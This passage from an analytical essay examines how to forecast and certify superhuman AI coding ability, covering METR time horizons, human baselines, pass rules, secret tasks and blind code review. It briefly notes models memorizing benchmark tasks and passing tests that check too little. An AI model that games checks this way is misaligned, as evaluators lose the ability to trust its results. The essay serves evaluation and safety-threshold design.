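| 5 | 8.4 months | March 2028 | 16.3 months |
| 18 | 15.0 months | September 2028 | 29.2 months |

The ratio of 2.3 is the spread that ErnestScribbler used for METR's baseliners. The ratios of 5 and 18 come from work on METR's own code, where contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers.

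The delay grows slowly as the ratio rises. Estimating that the best engineers are five times as fast as METR's baseliners, rather than four, moves the date by only five weeks. The pace of AI progress matters more. In January 2026, METR still stood by an extrapolation that put a one-month horizon in 2030. The faster doubling time moves that date to mid-2027, at least two and a half years earlier. That is at least twice the 15-month delay that would result, at the same doubling time, if the best engineers were 18 times as fast as the baseliners.

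### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula requires the threshold to stay at the same number of hours. Suppose a regulator chose 160 hours because a certain kind of project takes a contractor that long. Engineers who are 2.3 times as fast would finish it in about 70 hours, so the regulator should lower the threshold to 70, and the date would not move. The date moves later only if the threshold refers to the elite engineers' working time, such as "a month's work for the best engineer at the company".

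The formula also uses one speed ratio for tasks of every length. That is a poor assumption for the ratios of 5 and 18 because they come mostly from jobs that took a maintainer 5 to 20 minutes. If newcomers need the same 80 extra minutes on a job of any length, the delay for a 40-hour threshold is five days instead of 15 months. Lifland and colleagues make the same point in their 2025 forecast, noting that people have time to learn the codebase during a long task.

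The ratio due to skill might instead rise with task length, if the best engineers avoid mistakes that set others back weeks. Suppose they are twice as fast as METR's baseliners on tasks that take the baseliners 40 hours, and four times as fast on tasks that take them 160. When the AI's horizon quadruples from 40 to 160 hours on the baseliners' scale, it only doubles on the elite engineers' scale, from 20 to 40. Its doubling time over that range would be 7.2 months on the elite scale, compared with 3.6 on the baseliners'.

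Finally, the trend may not stay steady. In one version of the 2025 forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If that started now, the AI would reach 160 hours on the baseliners' scale in 6.8 months. Reaching 160 hours on the scale of engineers 18 times as fast would take about 10 more months, compared with 15 on a steady trend.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provides some evidence that progress has already sped up. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted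 most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, every delay would halve. But the 3.6-month figure already includes whatever acceleration has reached the models that METR tested, so a forecaster who halves it because of this estimate may be counting the same speed-up twice.

The shape of the trend can easily affect the date more than the choice of engineers does. METR pointed out in January that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how quickly the doublings speed up, could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

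### Equal ratios can produce unequal delays

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, *f*, that all the models share:

log-odds of success = ability of the AI − β × *f*(log₂ of human time)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. To check the curve, the 79 families of related tasks were divided into five groups. The curve was fitted to four groups and used to predict the results on the fifth, with each group left out in turn. It predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. The curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and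 30 minutes.

Because of the flat stretch, the same speed ratio can cause a long delay or almost none. Suppose elite engineers are five times as fast as METR's baseliners. If the threshold is five minutes of the elite engineers' time, the AI has to do tasks that take the baseliners 25 minutes. An AI that can do the baseliners' five-minute tasks can nearly do these too, so the delay might be a few weeks. If the threshold is one hour, the AI has to move from the baseliners' one-hour tasks to their five-hour tasks. The curve is close to straight there, so the full 8.4 months is a reasonable estimate.

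Leading models passed the flat stretch of the curve long ago, and for the strongest models in the data, the curve and the straight line give almost the same results. But METR's older tasks take at most about 30 hours, while a superhuman coder has to do work that takes weeks or months, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the straight line should continue that far. Even a large speed ratio would barely move the date if the curve flattens again, but a ratio of 2.3 could delay the claim by much more than 4.3 months if it steepens.

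The study also found that each AI's ability score, rescaled but not converted into hours through *f*, follows METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the study's corrected horizons do. METR's smooth trend may therefore describe a steady rise in ability better than a steady rise in hours. If so, the delay depends on how much harder the elite engineers' one-month tasks are for AI than the baseliners' are. A speed ratio is only an indirect guide to that difference, and the study can't provide the ratio because it takes METR's human times as given.

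### Matching people at every task length

A claim of parity can do without a fixed threshold. The online analysis that used METR's baseliners' failures to measure human reliability asks up to what length the AI succeeds more often than people do. Each success rate follows a curve with a starting level, α, and a steepness, β:

probability of success = σ(α − β × log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the task length in minutes and σ is the logistic function. The AI's curve starts higher and falls faster than the human curve, and the two cross where:

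log₂ *t* = (α of the AI − α of people) / (β of the AI − β of people)

α is 4.1 and β is 0.58 for GPT-5, compared with 2.55 and 0.39 for METR's baseliners. The curves cross at a task length of about four and a half hours, where both succeed a little over a third of the time. GPT-5 is more reliable than the baseliners on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

For Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months later, the crossing was at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. Its curve was almost as steep as the human one, 0.40 against 0.38, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. The analyst warned readers not to take the figure literally. If the AI leads by 0.72 in α, the curves cross at about 131,000 years when their steepness differs by 0.02, at 32 years when it differs by 0.03, and at 68 hours when it differs by 0.06.

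METR's fitted curve implies that its baseliners solve about 22% of 16-hour tasks, though early quitting probably lowered that figure. The analyst then replaced them with hypothetical people who solve 50% of those tasks. The task length at which Opus 4.5's success curve crosses the human curve fell from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date when AI would match people at every task length moved only from early 2026 to late 2026.

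Both results are possible because the crossing point shoots up just before parity. The analyst fitted a curve that depends on the time left, and an invented version with round numbers shows the effect:

crossing point in minutes = 1,000 / (months left before parity)²

The crossing is at 10 minutes ten months before parity and at 100,000 minutes three days before it. A stronger human baseline that delays parity by ten months can therefore cut the current crossing 10,000-fold. On a steady trend that doubles every 3.6 months, the AI would need almost four years to make up that factor.

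The small change in the date depends on this curve being right, which is doubtful. When the analyst instead extended the noisy trend in steepness as a straight line, parity moved to around 2029, so the choice of curve affected the date more than the choice of people did. One commenter objected that the steepness does not change consistently from one model to the next. The stronger baseline put parity at about the present, but METR has too few human attempts at long tasks to test that.

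Matching METR's human baseliners can also be a low standard. On the fitted curve, they would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks, so an AI could match them while failing about 97%. A company that wants to hand over a month-long project would find this standard useless and would do better to require a fixed success rate on tasks of a fixed length.

### Six months or ten years

In the best-known attempt to allow for weak baselines in a forecast, Lifland (2025) required a superhuman coder to have a time horizon of six months if measured on real work timed by the best humans, or ten years if measured on METR's tasks and baseliners. Both horizons assume an 80% success rate.

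Both figures describe the same AI, so they should give the same date. But someone who declares an AI a superhuman coder when METR's chart reaches a six-month horizon has left out a factor of 20 and, at the current doubling time, would be 15.6 months too early.

Lifland argued for the higher figure because METR's baseliners are not the best people, are not always experts in the task, and lack context. METR's tasks also leave out difficulties of real work, above all having to work without quick feedback on whether the work is right. But Lifland noted that some of METR's scoring is unrealistically strict, which would make its tasks harder than real ones and favor a lower figure.

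The forecast doesn't divide the factor of 20 between people and tasks, but any assumed speed ratio for the people implies a factor for the tasks.

| Factor due to baseliners | Factor due to unrealistic tasks | Months due to baseliners | Months due to tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| 18 | 1.1 | 15.0 | 0.5 |

The last row is the least plausible, because the 18-fold gap came from very short jobs and Lifland expected context to matter less on long ones. Unrealistic tasks therefore probably account for 7 to 11 of the 15.6 months. If so, replacing every METR baseliner with an elite engineer but keeping the same tasks would remove at most about half of the 15.6 months.

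Newer evidence also suggests a large gap between benchmarks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported from their own research work. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double steadily every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a lag of 18 months. The true lag would be longer, because Naam also found that from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

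Tasks alone can't explain Naam's ratios, because the companies' own staff are stronger and know more about their projects than METR's baseliners do. Like Lifland's factor of 20, the ratios combine differences in staff and in tasks. If the staff are five times as fast as the baseliners, for example, unrealistic tasks account for a factor of about 7. The benchmark figures are also conversions from Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, not METR's direct measurements, so the conversion could account for some of the gap.

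The size of the requirement is even less certain than its division. Lifland's ten-year figure has a range of one month to 1,200 years, and at the current doubling time agents would reach the two ends about 50 months apart. Nikola Jurkovic, a co-author of the forecast, put the requirement at a month and a half, partly because METR's baseliners had a horizon of 90 minutes. On the same trend, agents would reach Jurkovic's figure about 23 months before Lifland's, a larger difference than an 18-fold change in the engineers' speed would make.

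### Declaring too early or too late

If a company declares superhuman coding too early, people may act on an ability that the AI lacks. A developer whose safety rules require a halt could fall months behind its rivals by pausing unnecessarily. Employers might dismiss engineers whose work the agents can't yet do. Officials who impose emergency rules and then see nothing happen will find it harder to get support next time. Most of these mistakes are harmful but reversible, since companies can resume training and rehire people.

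A late declaration leaves the AI without the extra safeguards while it keeps improving. If the threshold is based on engineers five times as fast as METR's baseliners, then on a steady trend the AI's horizon will be five times as long when it passes as it was when it passed the baseliners' threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect an AI that can replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They fear that companies would let it build its own successors before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that China could steal the method for training it. If they are right, a delay of 8 to 15 months could mean that the official declaration, which was supposed to be a warning, comes after that AI has arrived.

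That forecast is uncertain. Its methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and the authors were surprised by METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, which influenced them more than any other source. Naam's comparison suggests a later date, because models that can reliably do only short pieces of real research work seem further from replacing researchers.

A simple rule for decisions under this uncertainty is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let *E* be the cost of taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, and *L* the cost of lacking one that was needed. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability that it is needed exceeds:

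*E* / (*E* + *L*)

The precaution is justified when the probability that it is needed exceeds 9%, if lacking it would then be ten times as bad as taking it unnecessarily. That threshold rises to 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. More frequent testing and better protection against theft are small enough burdens that weak evidence can justify them. A halt to development is a much larger burden, so it needs either stronger evidence or a very large possible harm.

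### A lower comparator for warnings, an elite one for certification

There is a good case for using competent professionals as the baseline for a warning threshold. They are easier to recruit than the best engineers, so testers can collect more attempts, and an AI will normally pass them first. If an AI can speed up research before it beats the best engineers, a threshold based on those engineers could give the warning too late. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this can happen, since AI may already account for most of a twofold acceleration, although nobody has shown that it meets the superhuman coder definition.

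The argument against basing a warning threshold on ordinary professionals is that AI models can cross it so early that people learn to ignore it. AI models passed the measured 1.5-hour horizon of METR's baseliners in 2025, and a threshold set there would have given no information about the large improvements since. A warning threshold therefore needs long tasks as well as a baseline of ordinary professionals. A threshold of completing half of all tasks that take a competent engineer a month would still be informative today.

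Elite engineers are the better baseline for certification because the claim is about the best engineers. If a certificate rests on contractors' times, critics can reply that a better engineer would have beaten the agent. The drawback of an elite baseline is that sceptics, or a company that wants to avoid its own safety rules, can always ask for one more engineer. Testers can prevent this by naming the selection criterion in advance. The certificate will still arrive late, so precautions shouldn't have to wait for it.

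### When the gap is too short to matter

With two thresholds, the time between reaching the first and the second is *D* × log₂(*r*), and this gap is useful only if it leaves people time to act. If the engineers are 10% faster than the baseliners, the gap is 15 days. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so it would be pointless to delay an announcement over that difference.

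Measurement error also limits how precisely either date can be estimated. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. At the current rate of progress, that is 3.6 months either way, and the 5.3-to-66-hour interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 13 months. Much of this error affects both thresholds equally, so testers can still be fairly confident that the AI will pass the lower one first. But if the elite engineers are less than about twice as fast as the other group, the gap between the two dates is smaller than the uncertainty in either one, and arguing publicly about which group to use would achieve little.

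If testers plan to start a study of elite engineers only after the warning, the gap also has to be long enough to complete it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. Twenty-five engineers each working 20 hours a week would need more than six weeks, even if the tasks were ready and everyone had agreed to take part. If the whole study takes six months, the engineers must be at least 3.2 times as fast as the baseliners for the results to arrive before the AI passes the elite threshold.

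At a ratio of 2.3, testers should have the elite engineers' results ready before the AI reaches the warning threshold. At a ratio of 5, they could start testing the engineers after the warning and still finish more than two months before the AI passes the elite threshold. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the time between the two thresholds at a ratio of 5 would shrink to about four months, and testers would have to start earlier in that case too.

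## Running a certification and checking its result

A certification has to convince people who took no part in it, including some who would prefer a different answer. Testers should therefore make most of their decisions before they see any results, in this order:

1. Write the claim, stating the engineers, tasks, conditions, measure and margin.
2. Fix the comparator and the pass rule, and lodge both with a third party.
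3. Commission new tasks, check them for faults and keep them secret.
4. Run the engineers and the agents under comparable conditions.
5. Have reviewers judge the work without knowing whether a person or an agent produced it.
6. Publish the data, including failed attempts and refusals.
7. Set a date on which the certificate expires.

A tester who chooses the comparator after the fourth step can pick either the best individual or the best attempt on each task, depending on which gives the result the tester wants.

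### The pass rule

Suppose the claim is that an agent beats elite engineers at changing large codebases. An engineer and the agent each attempt 30 tasks. The agent wins a task if its work is acceptable and it finishes sooner. It passes if the 95% interval for its share of wins lies entirely above 50%, the result of an even contest. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works for small samples, is:

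[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of wins, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 21 wins, the interval runs from about 52% to 83%, so the agent passes. With 20 wins, it runs from about 49% to 81%, so the agent fails.

A single task can therefore decide the outcome. If the testers see that the agent won 20 of 30 tasks and then drop one of the ten it lost as faulty, the agent has 20 wins from 29. The interval becomes 51% to 83%, and the agent passes. Testers can't forbid dropping tasks, because some really are faulty, but the people who decide which to drop shouldn't know who won them.

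Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. An agent that is only as good as the engineers has a 2% chance of winning 21 or more of 30 tasks. If a company tests ten such agents, each on a fresh set of tasks, there is a 19% chance that at least one will pass. Companies should therefore register every certification attempt in advance, including those they later abandon. Doria and colleagues dealt with the problem of repeated attempts in their reverse-engineering study by correcting for the 18 tests they ran on individual agents.

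The interval is also valid only if the tasks are independent. Suppose the 30 tasks come from ten projects, three from each, and whoever wins one task in a project always wins the other two. The agent's 21 wins then count as only seven wins out of ten, which gives an interval of 40% to 89%.

Thirty tasks are also too few to identify good agents reliably. An agent that would win 70% of such tasks in the long run has only a 59% chance of passing. With 100 tasks and a pass mark of 60 wins, its chance is about 99%. Testers should do this calculation, called a power calculation, before they set the budget.

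### From most tasks to any task

An agent that wins 21 tasks and loses nine has probably shown that it beats these engineers more than half the time on this kind of work. But the nine losses are hard to reconcile with a claim that it can do any task the best engineer can do.

Even 30 wins out of 30 would be consistent with a true loss rate of nearly 10%. To rule out a loss rate of 1% with 95% confidence, an agent needs 299 wins in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. At eight hours per task and $200 an hour, one human attempt at each of the 299 tasks would cost $478,400.

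Random selection can still miss rare but important work. If one task in 500 involves a fault that appears only when thousands of chips run together, a random set of 299 tasks has a 55% chance of including none. A rule for the stronger claim would therefore need a written list of the kinds of work the best engineers do, with enough tasks of each kind to judge the agent on it separately. With 20 kinds and 30 tasks of each, the human attempts would cost $960,000. The engineers should also nominate tasks they expect the agent to fail, because a deliberate search finds weaknesses faster than random selection.

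Requiring an agent to win every attempt would be too strict if its lead is small. If luck typically changes an engineer's time by a factor of 1.8, an agent that is twice as fast will still lose about 12% of the time. Testers should therefore repeat the comparison on similar tasks after a loss. The superhuman coder definition requires an agent to average 30 times the engineer's speed, and at that speed luck would almost never cause a loss. Several losses on one kind of work would then be strong evidence that the agent can't match the engineer at that work.

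No finite test can prove that an agent outperforms top engineers on every task. An accurate certificate would list the kinds of work covered and give, for each, the highest rate of losses to the engineers that is consistent with the results.

### Secret tasks

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 fixes to public Python projects, shows that models can memorize tasks that aren't secret. OpenAI reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description.

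The tests were often wrong too. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model failed at least some of the time, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests rejected correct code for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of that set is broken as well. The best model had scored 80.3%, so if only about 70% of the tasks are sound, it must have passed some broken ones. One likely reason is that some tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass.

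Certifiers should pay people to write new tasks, then have other engineers attempt them before the contest. They can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks and the pass rule, which is a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but would change if anyone altered them. If the agent runs on its developer's own computers, the developer could read the tasks, so the next certification needs new ones.

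### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests show whether code does certain things correctly, but seldom whether a project's maintainers would accept it. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged into the project as it stood.

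All four submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had a fault in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair such a submission. The agent's work could still save a maintainer time, since the whole job took 78 minutes, but the agent hadn't done the job by itself. The study is small and the model is old. METR's staff also judged the code by comparing it with the human solution, which might have led them to penalise valid alternatives.

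In a larger follow-up by METR (2026), four real maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI submissions without knowing their source. The maintainers would have merged only about half of the submissions that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The Decoder reports that judging by maintainers' decisions instead of tests cuts the estimated time horizon from about 50 minutes to about 8. At the current doubling time, this reduction amounts to a delay of nine and a half months, slightly more than the delay from using engineers five times as fast as METR's baseliners.

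The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. A more recent test, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), suggests that agents still have trouble with unstated requirements. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks from projects they maintain, with rules for what they would accept. For example, an agent told about a bug in one place may have to find the same bug elsewhere. A submission that breaks an essential rule scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%.

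That doesn't show that people would do better. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and Cognition says its checks often found subtle problems in the original code. A strong engineer working from the same brief instructions might also miss several of the rules. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in what the test rewards.

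### Blind review of human and AI code

In the 2026 study, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. A certifier who required reviewers to accept all of an agent's work would therefore set a standard that merged human code doesn't meet. METR reports each agent's result as a share of the human rate, so an agent whose code the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%.

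With only 47 human changes, however, the true human rate could range from about 54% to 80%. The same agent's adjusted score could then range from 43% to 63%, and METR doesn't include this uncertainty in its intervals. In a certification, reviewers should read as many human submissions as AI ones.

Hiding who wrote the code matters because many developers judge AI code more harshly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, code that had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganise existing code, 146 were less willing when AI had written the code and 21 were more willing. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, people who were unsure about code were more likely to withhold approval if it was written by AI than if it was written by a human, although their technical reasons for stopping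 a review were much the same for both.

Surveys record what people say they would do, but *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had behaved similarly in real projects, closing some contributions only because they looked AI-generated. Such distrust can be sensible in ordinary work, where nobody may be able to explain the code later, but in a certification it would make the agent lose for reasons other than the quality of its code.

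In a good review, someone outside the panel first removes signatures and anything else that identifies the author. Two maintainers then independently read each submission, in random order, and record whether they would merge it and why. They may ask for changes once, from people and agents alike, because most real code improves after comments. METR didn't let agents revise their code, whereas the human code had usually been revised once. Finally, the reviewers guess whether a person or an AI wrote each submission. If they guess right much more than half the time, the review wasn't really blind.

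Maintainers should review the submissions before anyone counts the wins. In the earlier example, if they reject one of the agent's 21 winning submissions, the agent has 20 wins and no longer passes.

### What to publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI abilities, written with advice from 23 experts. This version covers chemical and biological risks, but McCaslin and colleagues say that extending it to AI self-improvement would be fairly straightforward. For human baselines, they draw on recommendations that Wei and colleagues published the same year. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found that samples are often too small to give a stable baseline. Wei and colleagues also warn that testers sometimes shorten tests for people to save money, which makes the human and AI results harder to compare.

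Reviews of published benchmarks have found large gaps in reporting.

- *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on tests of AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.
- *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined studies in which people judge AI-written text. It found that 23% didn't say how many people took part, 65% didn't say which platform they came from, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size.
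- *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 16% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed had run any statistical test.

None of these reviews is about elite programmers, but a coding study with the same gaps couldn't support a claim of superhuman ability. If the study doesn't report its time limit, for instance, readers can't tell whether the contest lasted two hours or eight.

Applied to a panel of elite engineers, the main items on McCaslin and colleagues' list would require testers to publish:

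- the number of engineers, the criterion for choosing them, their specialities, how the testers found them, and how many refused;
- the time allowed and the time used, the tools, the pay and bonuses, and every difference between the human and AI conditions;
- the results for people and agents in the same form, with uncertainty for both;
- the results that would have reversed the verdict, and whether a third party knew of them beforehand.

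A certifier should add a record of every attempt, with an anonymous number for each engineer. Outsiders might still recognise members of a panel of twelve well-known engineers, so the public version may have to leave out employers and exact specialities. An independent auditor could check the full version.

### Who should run the test

An AI company has the easiest access to elite engineers because it employs them, but it also has the most at stake. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey of its staff as evidence that its models couldn't automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the sample too small and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

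A company's interests can influence a judgment even more when the result is close to a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company said it was plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. Readers learned of the disagreement only because Anthropic had let an outsider read the private report.

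Outside evaluators have less to gain from the result, but they depend on companies for access. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, yet AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. Its study of AI progress at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR kept the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

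Lorica adds that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. With a threshold of two, the choice of analysis could decide whether the result was a pass or a fail, so a pass rule has to specify the analysis as well as the threshold.

A coding certification should be easier for outsiders than that study was. If the evaluator writes the tasks and recruits the engineers, the results contain few company secrets, and the contract can bar the company from removing scores. The main difficulty is recruiting engineers, especially current AI company staff.

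A government body has no product to sell, and it might persuade several companies to release engineers for a few weeks, which no private evaluator could easily do. But officials may want a domestic company to win, or may want to avoid a verdict that obliges them to act. Public pay scales also make $500 an hour hard to justify. Governments can help without running the contest. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells British and American government institutes, before testing, which results would raise a model's risk level. It would be sensible for a government institute to hold the pass rule, an outside evaluator to run the test, and several AI companies to release engineers for the panel.

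### Expiry

A finding that an agent falls short goes out of date quickly. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, even if faulty tasks make both figures unreliable. A negative certificate should therefore last perhaps three months, and expire sooner if the agent's developer releases a stronger model.

A positive certificate can last longer, because the tested agent doesn't get worse. But it covers only that version, with the same software and computing budget, so a cheaper version with the same name needs a new test. If the comparison was with engineers using their normal AI tools, the certificate should also expire when those tools improve. A year is a reasonable limit in either case.

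### Judging a published claim

Few claims will meet all these conditions, but a flawed study can still support a weaker claim.

| What to look for | Warning sign | What the evidence would still support |
|---|---|---|
| How the testers chose the engineers | "Top engineers" with no criterion or count of refusals | The agent beat the people who took part |
| A pass rule fixed in advance | The rule first appears alongside the results | The agent did well enough to justify a registered repeat |
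| Enough independent tasks | No interval, or most tasks from one project | The agent won these particular tasks |
| New, secret tasks | Tasks from public projects | The agent can solve problems it may have seen before |
| Blind review of human and AI work | Automated tests only | The code does what the tests check |
| Tasks of every kind the claim covers | "Any task", based on a share of wins | The agent usually wins on the kinds tested |
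| An independent tester and open data | The developer ran the test and withheld the results of individual attempts | The company has reason to request an outside test |
| Version and expiry date | Only a product name, or an old test | The tested version reached this level on that date |
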